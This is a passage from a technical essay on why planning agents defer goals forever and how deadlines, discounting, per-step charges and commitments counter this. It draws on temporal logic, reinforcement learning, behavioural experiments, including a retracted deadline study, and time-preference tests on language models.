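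The paradox is also worth taking seriously because people see at once what the agent misses. If the agent will face the same choice at every later step and always choose the same way, it will never press the button unless it presses now. A formal account of good reasoning should yield this conclusion even if nobody builds the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude more cautiously that designers shouldn't rely on reasoning that merely seems plausible until they have a formal version that provably works.

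### Processes that wait for each other

Agents that act at the same time can also defer because they wrongly rely on each other. In *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, Finkbeiner and Passing (2022) consider two computer processes that must both eventually send a message for the system to succeed.

They start from an existing standard for judging each process separately. A strategy is dominant if, whatever the other process does, it succeeds whenever any alternative strategy would have. Sending the message immediately is dominant. So is waiting for the other message and then replying at the next step. If the other message comes, the waiting process replies and the system succeeds. If it never comes, the system fails whatever the waiting process does. But if both processes wait, neither ever sends a message.

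If the requirement is a safety property, two dominant strategies always form a dominant strategy for the whole system. This can fail for liveness properties, as it does here. An earlier remedy, bounded dominance, limits the number of steps a process may take without making progress. Designers have to choose the limit. If it is too low, every strategy can count as dominant, including bad ones, and if it is too high, finding a strategy can take too much computing time.

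Finkbeiner and Passing propose a standard called delay-dominance, which compares strategies step by step and needs no fixed limit. They translate the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the system's history and has some states marked as rejecting. In this example, the automaton is in a rejecting state while at least one message is still missing. A strategy is delay-dominant if, for every alternative strategy and every behaviour of the other process, each rejecting state it reaches is matched by one that the alternative reaches at the same step or later.

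Suppose the other process sends its message at step 5. A process that sent its own message at the start passes through its last rejecting state at step 5, but one that waited passes through another at step 6 because it still has to reply. Sending at the start produces no rejecting state at step 6 or later to match that one, so waiting is not delay-dominant. If the other message never comes, both strategies remain in rejecting states forever, and the process that sent its message did not cause the failure.

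The standard also works for the single-button agent. An agent that presses at step 10 goes through rejecting states that it would avoid by pressing immediately, so only an immediate press is delay-dominant. Here, delay-dominance in effect breaks the tie between acting and waiting in favour of acting.

Finkbeiner and Passing prove that every delay-dominant strategy is also dominant. They also prove that delay-dominant strategies work together if the automaton guarantees that whenever a strategy isn't delay-dominant, some finite part of its behaviour shows this. Finite behaviour can't show that a liveness requirement has been violated, but it can show that a strategy isn't delay-dominant when delays are compared. The main limitation is that the result depends on the automaton as well as the requirement. Some achievable requirements have no delay-dominant strategy, although Finkbeiner and Passing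 found this rare in practice.

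## Deadlines as a remedy

The simplest way to stop an agent from deferring forever is to give it a deadline. The goal "press the button eventually" becomes the bounded eventuality "press the button within k steps", where k is a fixed number. If the agent has not pressed the button after k steps, it has clearly failed. The deadline also gives most planners a reason to act, though often only at the last moment.

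### What a time limit adds

Suppose the agent has to press the button within 10 steps of step 0. If an observer sees it wait at every step from 0 to 10, the observer knows that it has failed, because no later press can meet the goal. This makes "within 10 steps" a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. If the agent only had to press the button eventually, no finite number of waits would show that it had failed.

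Ordinary linear temporal logic can express this limit by listing each step, as in "pressed now, or at the next step, or at the step after that" and so on up to step 10. But it can't express that some limit exists without naming one. This matters for systems that must respond repeatedly. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, point out that a system can satisfy "every request eventually gets a response" even if the waits grow without limit. For example, a print shop might finish its first order after one day, its second after two days and its thousandth after a thousand. Every customer gets their order, but whatever limit you name, some customer waits longer.

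No formula of ordinary linear temporal logic is true of exactly those runs in which the waits stay under some limit. The proof uses a standard fact about the finite automata into which these formulas can be translated:

1. If two formulas differ in meaning, they disagree about some run that ends by repeating the same loop forever.
2. A looping run contains only finitely many different waits. If every request gets a response, one of those waits is the longest.
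3. "Every request gets a response" and "every request gets a response within some limit" therefore agree about all looping runs.
4. If a formula expressed the second requirement, it would by step 1 have the same meaning as the first. But the print shop satisfies the first and not the second, which is a contradiction.

Logicians have added operators to fill this gap. *Prompt Delay* (Klein and Zimmermann, 2016) describes Prompt-LTL as the simplest of the resulting logics. It adds one operator, "prompt eventually". For a given k, "prompt eventually r" is true at step i if r is true at some step from i to i + k. A system meets the requirement if a single k works for every request in every possible run. The print shop fails the requirement because no such k exists.

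Requiring a limit of k steps without naming k does little for a one-off goal. If the button agent presses at step three billion, it meets the requirement with k = three billion, and no finite record of waits can show that there is no limit. The requirement does rule out an agent that presses with probability 0.1 at each step, because for every k there is some chance that it takes more than k steps.

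If an agent with finite memory and no randomness always responds eventually, whatever its environment does, then there is a limit on how long it can take. Suppose a program has 100 internal states. If the environment could keep it waiting for more than 100 steps, the program would be in the same state twice, and the environment could repeat its moves between those two points forever, so the program would never respond. The print shop therefore needs a counter that can grow without limit.

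A limit of this kind may be too large to be useful. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2015) cites a proof that if a system can meet a Prompt-LTL requirement, it can do so with a limit k that is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Some requirements need a k that large. For scale, 2^(2^n) is 65,536 when n is 4 and about 4.3 billion when n is 5.

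### What a deadline does to each cause of deferral

For an agent indifferent between pressing now and pressing later, a deadline breaks the tie only at the last step. If the agent must press by step 10, waiting at step 10 is worth 0, so even an agent that always waits when tied will press then.

A deadline works only if the agent still prefers pressing to failing at the last step. The earlier agent, which discounts the effort of pressing but not the goal, presses at the deadline if the effort is 0.5, because pressing is then worth 0.5. If the effort is 2, pressing is worth less than failing, so the agent lets the deadline pass, even though it approved the plan at step 0.

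A naive present-biased planner also waits until the last day, so a deadline only limits how much it loses by delaying. In the package example, cutting the limit from 30 days to a week reduces that loss from 58 to 12. If the planner could also give up, it would ship on the last day only if the reward were at least 15, which is how large the effort feels that day.

A deadline supplies the base case missing from the reasoning of an agent that trusts its later selves, as long as every successor inherits the same last step. If each agent can give the next one an extra step, deferral can again continue indefinitely.

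### Deadlines that move

A deadline of "within 10 steps" can mean within 10 steps of the start or within 10 steps of the current step. These are the same at step 0, but if the agent counts from the current step, at step 6 its deadline is step 16 instead of step 10. It always has 10 steps left, so it can defer forever, as a planner with a moving horizon can.

Replacing the old deadline with a new one at each step is a mistake because it lets the agent keep deferring. If the agent had to press the button within 10 steps of step 0, within 10 steps of step 1, and so on, with every deadline still in force, it would have to press by step 10 to meet the first.

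An agent can easily make this mistake when it has to replan. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive new goals while they are still working on old ones. Such an agent needs a new plan that meets both goals, with the original goal evaluated from the beginning, including everything that has happened since, and the new goal evaluated from the current moment. Suppose the button agent must press the button within 10 steps and receives a new errand every 6 steps. If it restarts the count with each errand, it never has to press the button, but if it keeps the original count, it has 4 steps left when the first errand arrives.

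De Giacomo and colleagues translate each goal into an automaton that reads events as they happen. When a new goal arrives, the old automaton stays in its current state and only the new goal's automaton starts from the beginning.

They also consider rewriting the goal at each step. "Pressed within 10 steps" means "pressed now, or pressed within 9 steps of the next step", so if the agent waits one step, the remaining goal is "pressed within 9 steps". The agent needs no separate clock because the goal includes the number of steps left. In their experiments, this method was too slow to compete when the program built a new automaton from each rewritten goal.

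### Goals that require the agent to stop

De Giacomo and colleagues use a version of temporal logic for finite histories, in which an agent must eventually stop after completing its goal. If the agent stops with the button up, "eventually pressed" is false. An observer can therefore tell whether the agent has failed once it has stopped, but not while it is still waiting. The logic sets no deadline for stopping, so a successful history can be of any length.

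The usual method of planning for such goals prevents deferral if the agent follows the plan it produces. The planner works backwards from the states in which the agent has met the goal. It adds every state from which some action is sure to lead to a state already listed, and repeats this until there are none left to add. For each state it adds, it can record such an action. An agent that takes the recorded actions gets closer to the goal at every step, so it reaches the goal in no more steps than there are states.

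For the button, the list starts with "pressed". Pressing leads from "unpressed" to "pressed", so the planner adds "unpressed" to the list and records the action "press". It can't record "wait", because waiting leaves the button unpressed, and "unpressed" wasn't on the list yet. The agent therefore presses immediately, even though its goal has no deadline.

### A student with two projects

Kleinberg and Oren show how an extra deadline can help a naive planner that would otherwise give up. In their example, a student has to complete two projects by the end of a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16 units. Her β is 1/2, so she gives later effort half its full weight. The reward always comes after the work, so passing seems worth only 8 to her throughout the course.

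- In week 1, the cheapest plan seems to be to do nothing now and one project in each of the next two weeks, for 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. She does nothing.
- In week 2, one project now and one later seems to cost 4 + 2 = 6. Leaving both until week 3 seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she again does nothing.
- In week 3, doing both projects costs 9, which is more than 8. She drops the course.

She has spent 2 and gained nothing, although doing the projects in separate weeks would have earned a reward of 16 at a total cost of 9.

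Suppose the instructor requires the first project by the end of week 2. This deletes the task graph's node for a student who has finished no projects after two weeks. In week 2 she can no longer put off both projects, so she does one, because the perceived effort of 6 is less than the perceived reward of 8. In week 3 the other project takes 4 units of effort, so she does that too and passes. An unbiased student would gain nothing from the rule, because she would already have chosen one of the plans that take the least total effort.

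An earlier deadline isn't always better, however. The same model gives these results for other rules:

| Rule | What the student does | Effort spent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects by the end of week 3 | Nothing for two weeks, then quits | 2 | 0 |
| First by the end of week 2, second by the end of week 3 | One project in week 2 and one in week 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Both by the end of week 2 | Nothing for one week, then quits | 1 | 0 |
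| Both by the end of week 1 | Quits at once | 0 | 0 |

Moving the single deadline earlier only makes the agent quit sooner. The extra deadline works because it splits the work into parts she is willing to do when each is due.

### Experiments with people

For two decades, the best-known evidence that such deadlines help people came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026), so its results no longer count as evidence.

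The paper describes 60 students who had three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors. They would earn 10 cents for each error they found and lose a dollar for each day they were late. One group had weekly deadlines, another chose its own, and the third had only the final deadline. According to the paper, the group with weekly deadlines found the most errors and the group with only the final deadline found the fewest.

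Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined the data file and concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. Students with weekly deadlines supposedly found 136 errors on average and those with only the final deadline found 71, an implausibly large difference for such a study. In the final-deadline group, 18 of the 20 students found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts as another student did. Students who did well on one text were also hardly more likely to do well on the next.

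The paper's other study compared the grades of 99 professionals taking a course. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, Simonsohn and colleagues report evidence that someone altered 13 of the final grades. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found this evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that it is unclear how this happened.

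*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants and twice the pay and penalties. It found no detectable effect of deadlines on errors found, days late or earnings. Many participants didn't finish. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the largest share of its texts, 52 percent, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. An earlier run with 120 participants gave nearly the same results.

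The same two economists had already run a different test. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order in their own time. Of these students, 81 had one week to do one list for $20, and 197 had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. A list earned nothing if it was late or contained a mistake. The students completed these shares of the lists:

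| Task | Final deadline only | Evenly spaced deadlines | Students could set earlier deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list in one week | 45.6% | Not tested | 57.1% |
| Three lists in two weeks | 47.0% | 40.6% | 36.8% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. In the second row, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer lists than those with only the final deadline. This is the opposite of what Ariely and Wertenbroch reported.

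The timing of the work suggests why the extra deadlines didn't help. Many students started shortly before a deadline, made a mistake and had no time to correct it. For the first two lists, the group with an extra deadline had at least roughly as many students finished by that date as the group without one. But students without the extra deadlines could keep working, and more of them had finished by the end. Bisin and Hyndman think students also overestimated how likely they were to complete the lists and to keep trying after a failed attempt.

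Differences between the two designs might have explained the conflict. In the proofreading study, students lost only some money for late work and could earn something for a partly corrected text, whereas the alphabetizing task was all or nothing. But the replication kept the milder rules and still found no benefit. Hyndman and Bisin also describe a 2011 experiment by Burger and colleagues, who offered students $95 for 75 hours of study over five weeks. About 40 percent of those with weekly targets completed the hours, compared with over 60 percent of those without.

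People seem to want deadlines, whether or not they benefit from them. In the replication, about nine in ten participants who could set deadlines did so. In the alphabetizing experiment, 31 percent of students set a deadline for a single list, and 33 to 62 percent, depending on the session, set one for the first of three lists.

All these experiments tested the effect of adding earlier deadlines when every participant already had a final one. Their results count against the claim that adding more deadlines reliably gets more work done. They do not refute the weaker claim that some deadline is better than none, because no experiment compared a deadline with a pure eventual goal.

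People may also need to know exactly when a deadline falls. *The Timing of Suboptimality* reports that people divided their time between competing tasks nearly optimally when they knew the deadline. When the deadline was uncertain, they spent too much time on immediate rewards early on and tried to catch up too late.

### Choosing the limit

A limit that is too short makes the goal impossible. If the walk to the button takes 12 steps, a 10-step limit makes every policy worth 0, so the agent has no reason to set off. An agent that misses a 10-step limit also has no reason to press the button at step 11, although the person who set the goal probably still wants it pressed.

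Tentrup and colleagues note that if a system can meet a requirement within some limit k, it can also meet it within any larger limit. There is therefore a smallest workable limit. Checking whether a workable limit exists takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, no longer than the same problem for ordinary temporal logic. The best exact method they knew of for finding the smallest limit takes triply exponential time.

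A faster method finds a response time limit that is at most twice the smallest that works. It gives the system an imaginary lamp that it can switch between two colours. The lamp can't stay the same colour for more than k steps, and the system must respond before the lamp changes colour a second time, so every response comes within 2k steps. The method increases k until it finds a value that works.

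Even the smallest workable limit k may not be the best choice, because responding faster can require a larger program. Tentrup and colleagues construct requirements that a program with a fixed number of states can meet only if k is exponentially large. A much smaller k is possible, but only with exponentially many states.

An agent also can't guarantee that it will meet a deadline if others decide when it gets to act. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of processes that share data, where one can start writing only when no other is reading or writing. In systems where processes take turns, a scheduler can let every process act infinitely often and still make one of them wait longer and longer between turns, with no limit on the wait. For many such systems, Jacobs and colleagues therefore study guarantees that assume the scheduler lets each process move at least once every b steps. The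 designer of the button agent could promise a press within 10 of the agent's own turns, but a limit in minutes would also depend on whoever schedules those turns.

If the effort a task takes varies from day to day, a deadline can remove the chance to wait for an easier day. Bisin and Hyndman point out that a person whose preferences don't shift over time would therefore never set one. A present-biased person might still gain from a deadline, but only if it prevents more harm than the lost chance is worth.

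The choice of deadline can matter a lot when the button may break at any step. Given a deadline, the planner that restarts its calculation at every step presses at the last permitted step. The best deadline, step 17, gives a result worth 0.77 as valued from step 0, while a deadline of step 200 gives 0.13 because the button has probably broken by then.

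## Discounting and charges for delay as a remedy

A deadline gives an agent a reason to act at the last step, but often no reason to act sooner. A designer can instead penalize every step of delay, either by discounting the goal or by charging the agent a fixed amount for each step it waits. Both changes usually give the agent a best time to act. But the agent may then take risks that it would avoid if delay were not penalized.

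### Discounting the goal itself

If the button agent discounts the goal by 0.99 per step, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step 0.99. The tie disappears, so the agent presses at once. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* that with discounting, always taking the highest-scoring action produces an optimal policy.

Discounting can also end the wait when later dates bring larger rewards. In the example by Lattimore and Hutter in which collecting after t moves brings (t + 1)/(t + 2), the agent with a two-step horizon never collects. An agent that discounts geometrically at 0.9 instead maximises

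0.9^t × (t + 1)/(t + 2).

This is 0.500 for t = 0, 0.600 for t = 1, 0.608 for t = 2 and 0.583 for t = 3, and it keeps falling. The agent therefore plans to move twice and collect 3/4. After two moves, collecting is worth 0.75 and moving once more is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent collects as planned. Agents with geometric discounting always keep to their plans.

The length of the wait depends on the discount factor γ. The agent gains by moving on from t as long as

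1 − γ < 1/(t + 2)².

The best number of moves is 2 when γ is 0.9, 30 when it is 0.999 and about 1,000 when it is 0.999999. Any discount ends the wait in this example, but a very weak one may not end it soon enough to be useful.

Discounting the goal may not help if the agent discounts its effort more heavily. The earlier agent discounts the effort of pressing, 0.5, by a factor of 0.9 per step. If it discounts the goal by 0.99 and recalculates at every step, it always plans to press 17 steps later, just as it did when the button could break, so it never presses. It presses at once only if the goal's factor is below 0.95, because one step of delay then loses more than the 0.05 it saves in effort. Using 0.9 for both the goal and the effort meets this condition and keeps the agent's preferences consistent.

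### A fixed charge for each step

Suppose the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example doesn't discount but has 0.06 subtracted from its reward for each move. Collecting is then worth 0.50 immediately, 0.61 after one move, 0.63 after two and 0.62 after three, so the agent again collects after two moves.

Over short delays, a small charge and mild discounting have almost the same effect. A reward of 1 that comes after five steps is worth 0.951 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.95 with a charge of 0.01 per step. The effects diverge over long delays. After 200 steps, the discounted reward is still worth 0.13, but the reward minus the charges is −1.

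An agent charged for delay may therefore prefer to give up. If quitting ends the charge, the agent will abandon any goal worth 1 that is more than 100 steps away. A discounting agent has no such reason to quit, because a late success is always worth more than nothing. The designer can prevent quitting by continuing the charge until the agent achieves the goal.

But a charge that continues until success causes problems if the agent can fail permanently. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that standard shortest-path models assume the agent can reach the goal from every state. These models therefore can't represent an aeroplane that might crash in a storm. If the charge continued after a crash, the total value of crashing would be minus infinity, and so would the value of any flight that might crash, whether the chance was 1 percent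 or 99 percent. If the charge stopped at the crash, an agent 150 steps from its destination would do better to crash immediately, for 0, than to arrive, for −0.5. Discounting avoids both problems by making a crash worth 0 and any arrival worth more.

The two remedies also differ when the reward keeps growing. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 today and gains 0.03 every day. With a charge of 0.01 for each day of delay, the owner never drinks the wine, because the daily gain is always larger than the charge. An owner who instead multiplies the wine's value by 0.99 for each day of delay drinks it after 66 days. But if the wine's value grows by 2 percent a day, this owner never drinks it either, because the growth is always larger than the discount.

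### How much discounting offsets present bias

Mild discounting may not be enough to stop a present-biased planner from deferring. Suppose a task takes an effort of 2 and brings a reward of 10 shortly afterwards, within the same step. A naive planner with β = 0.7 multiplies that reward by 0.7, and it applies an ordinary discount factor δ for each full step of delay.

- Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5.
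- Acting at the next step is worth 0.7 × δ × (10 − 2) = 5.6δ.

The planner acts now only if 5.6δ is less than 5, so δ must be below about 0.893. If δ is 0.95, waiting is worth 5.32, so the planner waits. It faces the same comparison at every later step and never does the task, although each step of delay reduces the task's value by 5 percent.

For an effort c and a reward R, the planner acts only if

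1 − δ > (1 − β)c / (β(R − c)).

The discount it needs therefore depends on the task as well as the bias:

| β | Effort | Reward | Planner acts only if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 10 | 0.893 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 100 | 0.991 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 0.972 |

A discount factor of 0.893 reduces a reward 20 steps away to about a tenth of its value, so a planner that applied it to everything would neglect its other long-term goals.

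A charge on this one task would do less damage. If δ is 1, waiting is worth 5.6 before any charge, compared with 5 for acting. A charge just above 0.6 makes acting the better choice if it applies when the planner decides to wait. If it applies one step later, the planner multiplies it by 0.7, so the charge has to be more than 0.86.

A sophisticated planner, which foresees its own bias, needs much less help. If δ is 0.95, it values a two-step delay at 5.05 and a three-step delay at 4.80. It accepts the first but not the second, so it never waits more than two steps.

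### Speed against reliability

Discounting makes a late success worth less than an early one, so an agent may risk permanent failure to save time. Suppose one route to the button is certain to succeed but takes n steps longer than another, which has a 1 percent chance of permanent failure. An agent with discount factor γ takes the risky route if γ^n is less than 0.99. If γ is 0.9, it takes the risk to save a single step. If γ is 0.999, it does so only to save at least 11 steps, and if γ is 0.9999, at least 101.

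With a known set of routes, then, a designer can choose γ high enough to put reliability first. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for tasks with a maximum length and finitely many policies. Let p be a policy's chance of success and L the average number of steps it takes when it succeeds. When γ is close to 1, the policy's discounted value is approximately

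p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

The chance of success dominates this expression, and speed decides between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea by training language models to solve mathematics problems. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning as one step, and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for each token. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 percent. On the harder MATH set, the average response fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy fell from 64.8 to 64.6 percent.

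Ayoub and colleagues got these results by trying several discount factors and reporting the one that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training. In a separate test with a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could make them less accurate. They also warn that a model whose behaviour changes too fast under discounting can learn to stop prematurely and forget how to reason. The experiments are evidence that discounting can make a model faster without making it less reliable. They don't test whether it prevents indefinite deferral, because every response had a maximum length.

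Raising γ doesn't help with some goals that the agent must achieve repeatedly. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes an agent that has to keep returning to a goal state and receives a reward of 1 for each visit. It can take a safe route that returns every second step, or a risky one that returns every step but may lead to a trap. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) sets the chance of the trap at 1 percent. The safe route is then worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the risky one 0.99/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ² gives 1 and 0.99(1 + γ), so the agent prefers the risky route whenever γ is above about 0.01. The risky route yields almost twice as many visits, and a higher γ gives the extra visits more weight.

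A learner in an unknown environment has a similar difficulty with a single eventual goal. Suppose γ is 0.999 and one harmless action presses the button with probability 0.0001 at each step. An agent that keeps trying it will succeed with probability one, but the action's discounted value is only about 0.09. A gamble that either presses the button at once or breaks it, with equal chances, is worth 0.5. For any γ below 1, a slow enough safe action is worth less than the gamble. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that no translation of such goals into discounted rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the translation can't depend on the environment's probabilities.

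Shao (2025) proves in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that for any finite environment, there are a discount factor and a limit on rewards that make the best discounted policy also the most reliable. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the discount factor and limit that work depend on the environment.

### Discounting only the visits to the goal

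Voloshin and colleagues propose a different remedy, eventual discounting. The agent receives 1 for its first visit to a goal state, γ for its second, γ² for its third and so on. The steps between visits aren't discounted, so an endless series of visits is worth 1/(1 − γ) however far apart they are. In the example with the trap, the safe route is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the risky one only 0.99/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses the safe route whatever γ is.

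The method can still reward a run that visits the goal several times and then fails. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in the chance of success is at most

2 × ln(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest average number of goal visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. If O is 5, the limit is about 10 percentage points when γ is 0.99 and 1 point when γ is 0.999. For the button agent, O is 0, because a run that fails never reaches the state in which the button is down. Eventual discounting therefore costs it no reliability at all.

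It also gives the agent no reason to hurry. A press at step 3 and a press at step three billion are both worth 1/(1 − γ), so pressing now and waiting one more step are again tied. Jackermeier and Abate raise this objection and discount every step instead, accepting a slightly lower chance of success in return for speed. Rewarding the agent for its long-run average has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates temporal goals into average rewards in a way that preserves the best policies, but a finite delay doesn't change an average over an endless run.

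An agent can be reliable and still have a reason to hurry if it treats reliability and speed as separate aims. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) use eventual discounting for the goal and add a second reward with ordinary discounting, which could penalise each step of waiting. They multiply the goal's value by a weight λ. If λ is large enough, the agent first maximises the goal's value and uses the second reward only to choose among the policies that achieve this maximum. The required λ depends on the gap between the best policies and the next best. Designers rarely know this gap, so in practice they have to tune λ.

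In the method of So and colleagues, the planner instead works out the best score it can achieve and the fewest steps needed to achieve it. It then uses that number of steps as a countdown. For the button, the countdown is one step, so the agent presses it immediately. Unlike a deadline set by a designer, this limit can't be too short to achieve the best score.

An agent that puts reliability strictly before speed can still defer indefinitely if every delay makes success slightly more likely. It would never stop climbing Brožek's ladder, for example. Such cases are excluded by So and colleagues, who assume that the score can take only finitely many values.

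### Temporal logic with discounting

Discounting can also be part of the language in which a designer states the goal. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a temporal logic in which a statement has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. For a discount factor λ:

- "Eventually p" is worth λ^n if p is first true at step n, and 0 if p is never true.
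- "Always p" is worth 1 − λ^n if p is first false at step n, and 1 if p is never false.

If λ is 0.9, pressing the button at step 10 is worth 0.35 and pressing it at step 50 is worth 0.005. Every step of delay lowers the value, whereas Prompt-LTL requires only that the wait have some limit.

A discounted goal can still call for a long wait. Suppose a guard has two orders, always to stay at the desk and eventually to leave it. In ordinary logic, no one can obey both. In the discounted version, with discount factor λ, a guard who leaves after k steps scores 1 − λ^k on the first order and λ^k on the second, and the combined score is the lower of the two. The guard does best when both scores are about 0.5, which means leaving after 69 steps if λ is 0.99 and after 693 if λ is 0.999.

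Designers can give different parts of a goal different discount factors, but Alur and colleagues show that the best policy may then need unlimited memory. Finite memory is enough when the whole goal uses a single factor.

### Learning an eventual goal from experience

The agents considered so far mostly know how their environment works. A learner has to find out by trying actions, and researchers often ask for a guarantee that after some finite number of tries, its policy will probably be close to the best. They call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Yang and colleagues ruled out this guarantee for "eventually reach state h", because in their two worlds the right action succeeds with a probability p that may be too small for the learner to detect.

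Discounting makes the guarantee possible because a learner can detect a large p quickly and loses little by ignoring a small one. If γ is 0.9, even the right action is worth less than 10p, because success usually comes late. A learner that picks the wrong action when p is 0.001 therefore loses less than 0.01. Without discounting, the same mistake turns certain success into certain failure. Alur and colleagues prove that PAC learning is possible for every goal in their discounted logic. This is possible only because discounting changes the goal, so that a success that takes a thousand steps counts for almost nothing.

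Designers who want to keep the original goal can instead give the learner more information, such as the minimum probability of any possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01, any particular possible result of an action has a more than 99 percent chance of appearing within 500 tries. PAC algorithms exist for learners given such a minimum.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, show what a learner can do without knowing the minimum. Their algorithm works in stages:

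1. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2^k. It also sets both its error tolerance and its permitted chance of a bad result to 1/2^k.
2. It tries actions often enough to meet those standards if the assumption is correct, and then computes a policy.
3. At some stage the assumed minimum falls below the true one. If the true minimum is 0.001, this happens at stage 10.
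4. At some later stage the error tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best simple policies and the next best. Any policy that meets the standard must then be optimal.
5. The permitted chances of a bad result add up to a finite number, so with probability one only finitely many stages go wrong.

From some stage onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but the algorithm can't determine when it has reached that stage because this depends on unknown probabilities. Like an open-ended eventual goal, the guarantee has no deadline, so no finite record of the algorithm's progress could refute it.

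Waiting also causes a problem for the algorithm, which keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each state's value, starting from 0 and 1. If the agent can stay in a loop forever, the loop's upper estimate can remain at 1 because it depends only on itself, like the value of always waiting in the equation v = v. Palasamudram and colleagues solve this by merging all the states of a loop into one and considering the actions that lead out of it. For the button agent, the only such action is to press.

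### Which remedy suits which cause

A binding commitment is the only remedy that doesn't change what the agent values. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself to a plan. In their example, the two-step agent can collect 1/2 at step 1 or commit to collecting 2/3 at step 2. If it foresees that it would otherwise never collect, the commitment is worth up to 1/6 to it.

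For an agent that trusts its successors, discounting and charges both make waiting worse than pressing. Both also keep the belief in a later press from supporting itself. With a charge f for each step of waiting, the equation for always waiting becomes v = v − f, which no finite number satisfies. Neither remedy helps an agent whose theory includes the full trust assumption, because that theory proves every statement, including that waiting is best.

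| Cause | Fixed deadline | Geometric discounting | Charge per step | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price on delay | The agent acts, but often only at the last step, because waiting costs nothing before then. | The agent acts if it discounts goal and effort equally and the reward doesn't grow faster than the discount shrinks it. | The agent acts once the charge exceeds what it gains from one more wait. | The agent acts on the date it commits to, although a later date may always have been better. |
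| Present bias | A naive planner waits until the last step and then acts only if the effort still seems worthwhile. | Mild discounting often fails, because the planner loses less by waiting than it seems to save in effort. | The planner acts if the charge exceeds that apparent saving, and a charge it pays immediately can be smaller. | A planner that foresees its bias can use a commitment, but a naive one sees no need for it. |
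| Moving horizon | The agent acts if the deadline stays on a fixed date instead of moving with the horizon. | The agent keeps its plans if discounting replaces the horizon, because the relative weights of dates then stay the same. | The agent acts if the goal lies within its horizon and the charge exceeds the gain from waiting. | The agent carries out its first plan, because its later preferences can no longer change it. |
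| Trust in successors | The last agent has no successor to rely on, so it acts, provided that every agent inherits the same deadline. | An agent with a sound theory acts at once, because even a successor's certain press is worth less than its own. | An agent with a sound theory acts at once, because leaving the press to a successor adds at least one charge. | The agent's trust becomes justified if no successor can undo the commitment. |

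## Choice experiments on language models

Nobody writes a discount schedule into a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to produce more text, so researchers infer its time preferences from its answers. They usually offer it a smaller sum of money soon or a larger sum later. But a present-biased planner defers only if its preference between two dates changes as the earlier date arrives. Impatience alone is not enough, and few of these experiments could detect such a change in preference.

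### What a hyperbolic fit implies

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a payment of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 at 12 months, for example, a dollar 12 months away has a weight of 0.5. They then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights. GPT-4o's answers fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential curve poorly. Larger models generally fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. This trend covers only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the others.

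Hyperbolic discounting predicts preference reversals, as the earlier choice between two efforts showed. For example, a model that weights money n months away by 1/(1 + 0.1n) prefers $1,500 in 30 months to $1,000 in 24 months, but takes the $1,000 when month 24 arrives.

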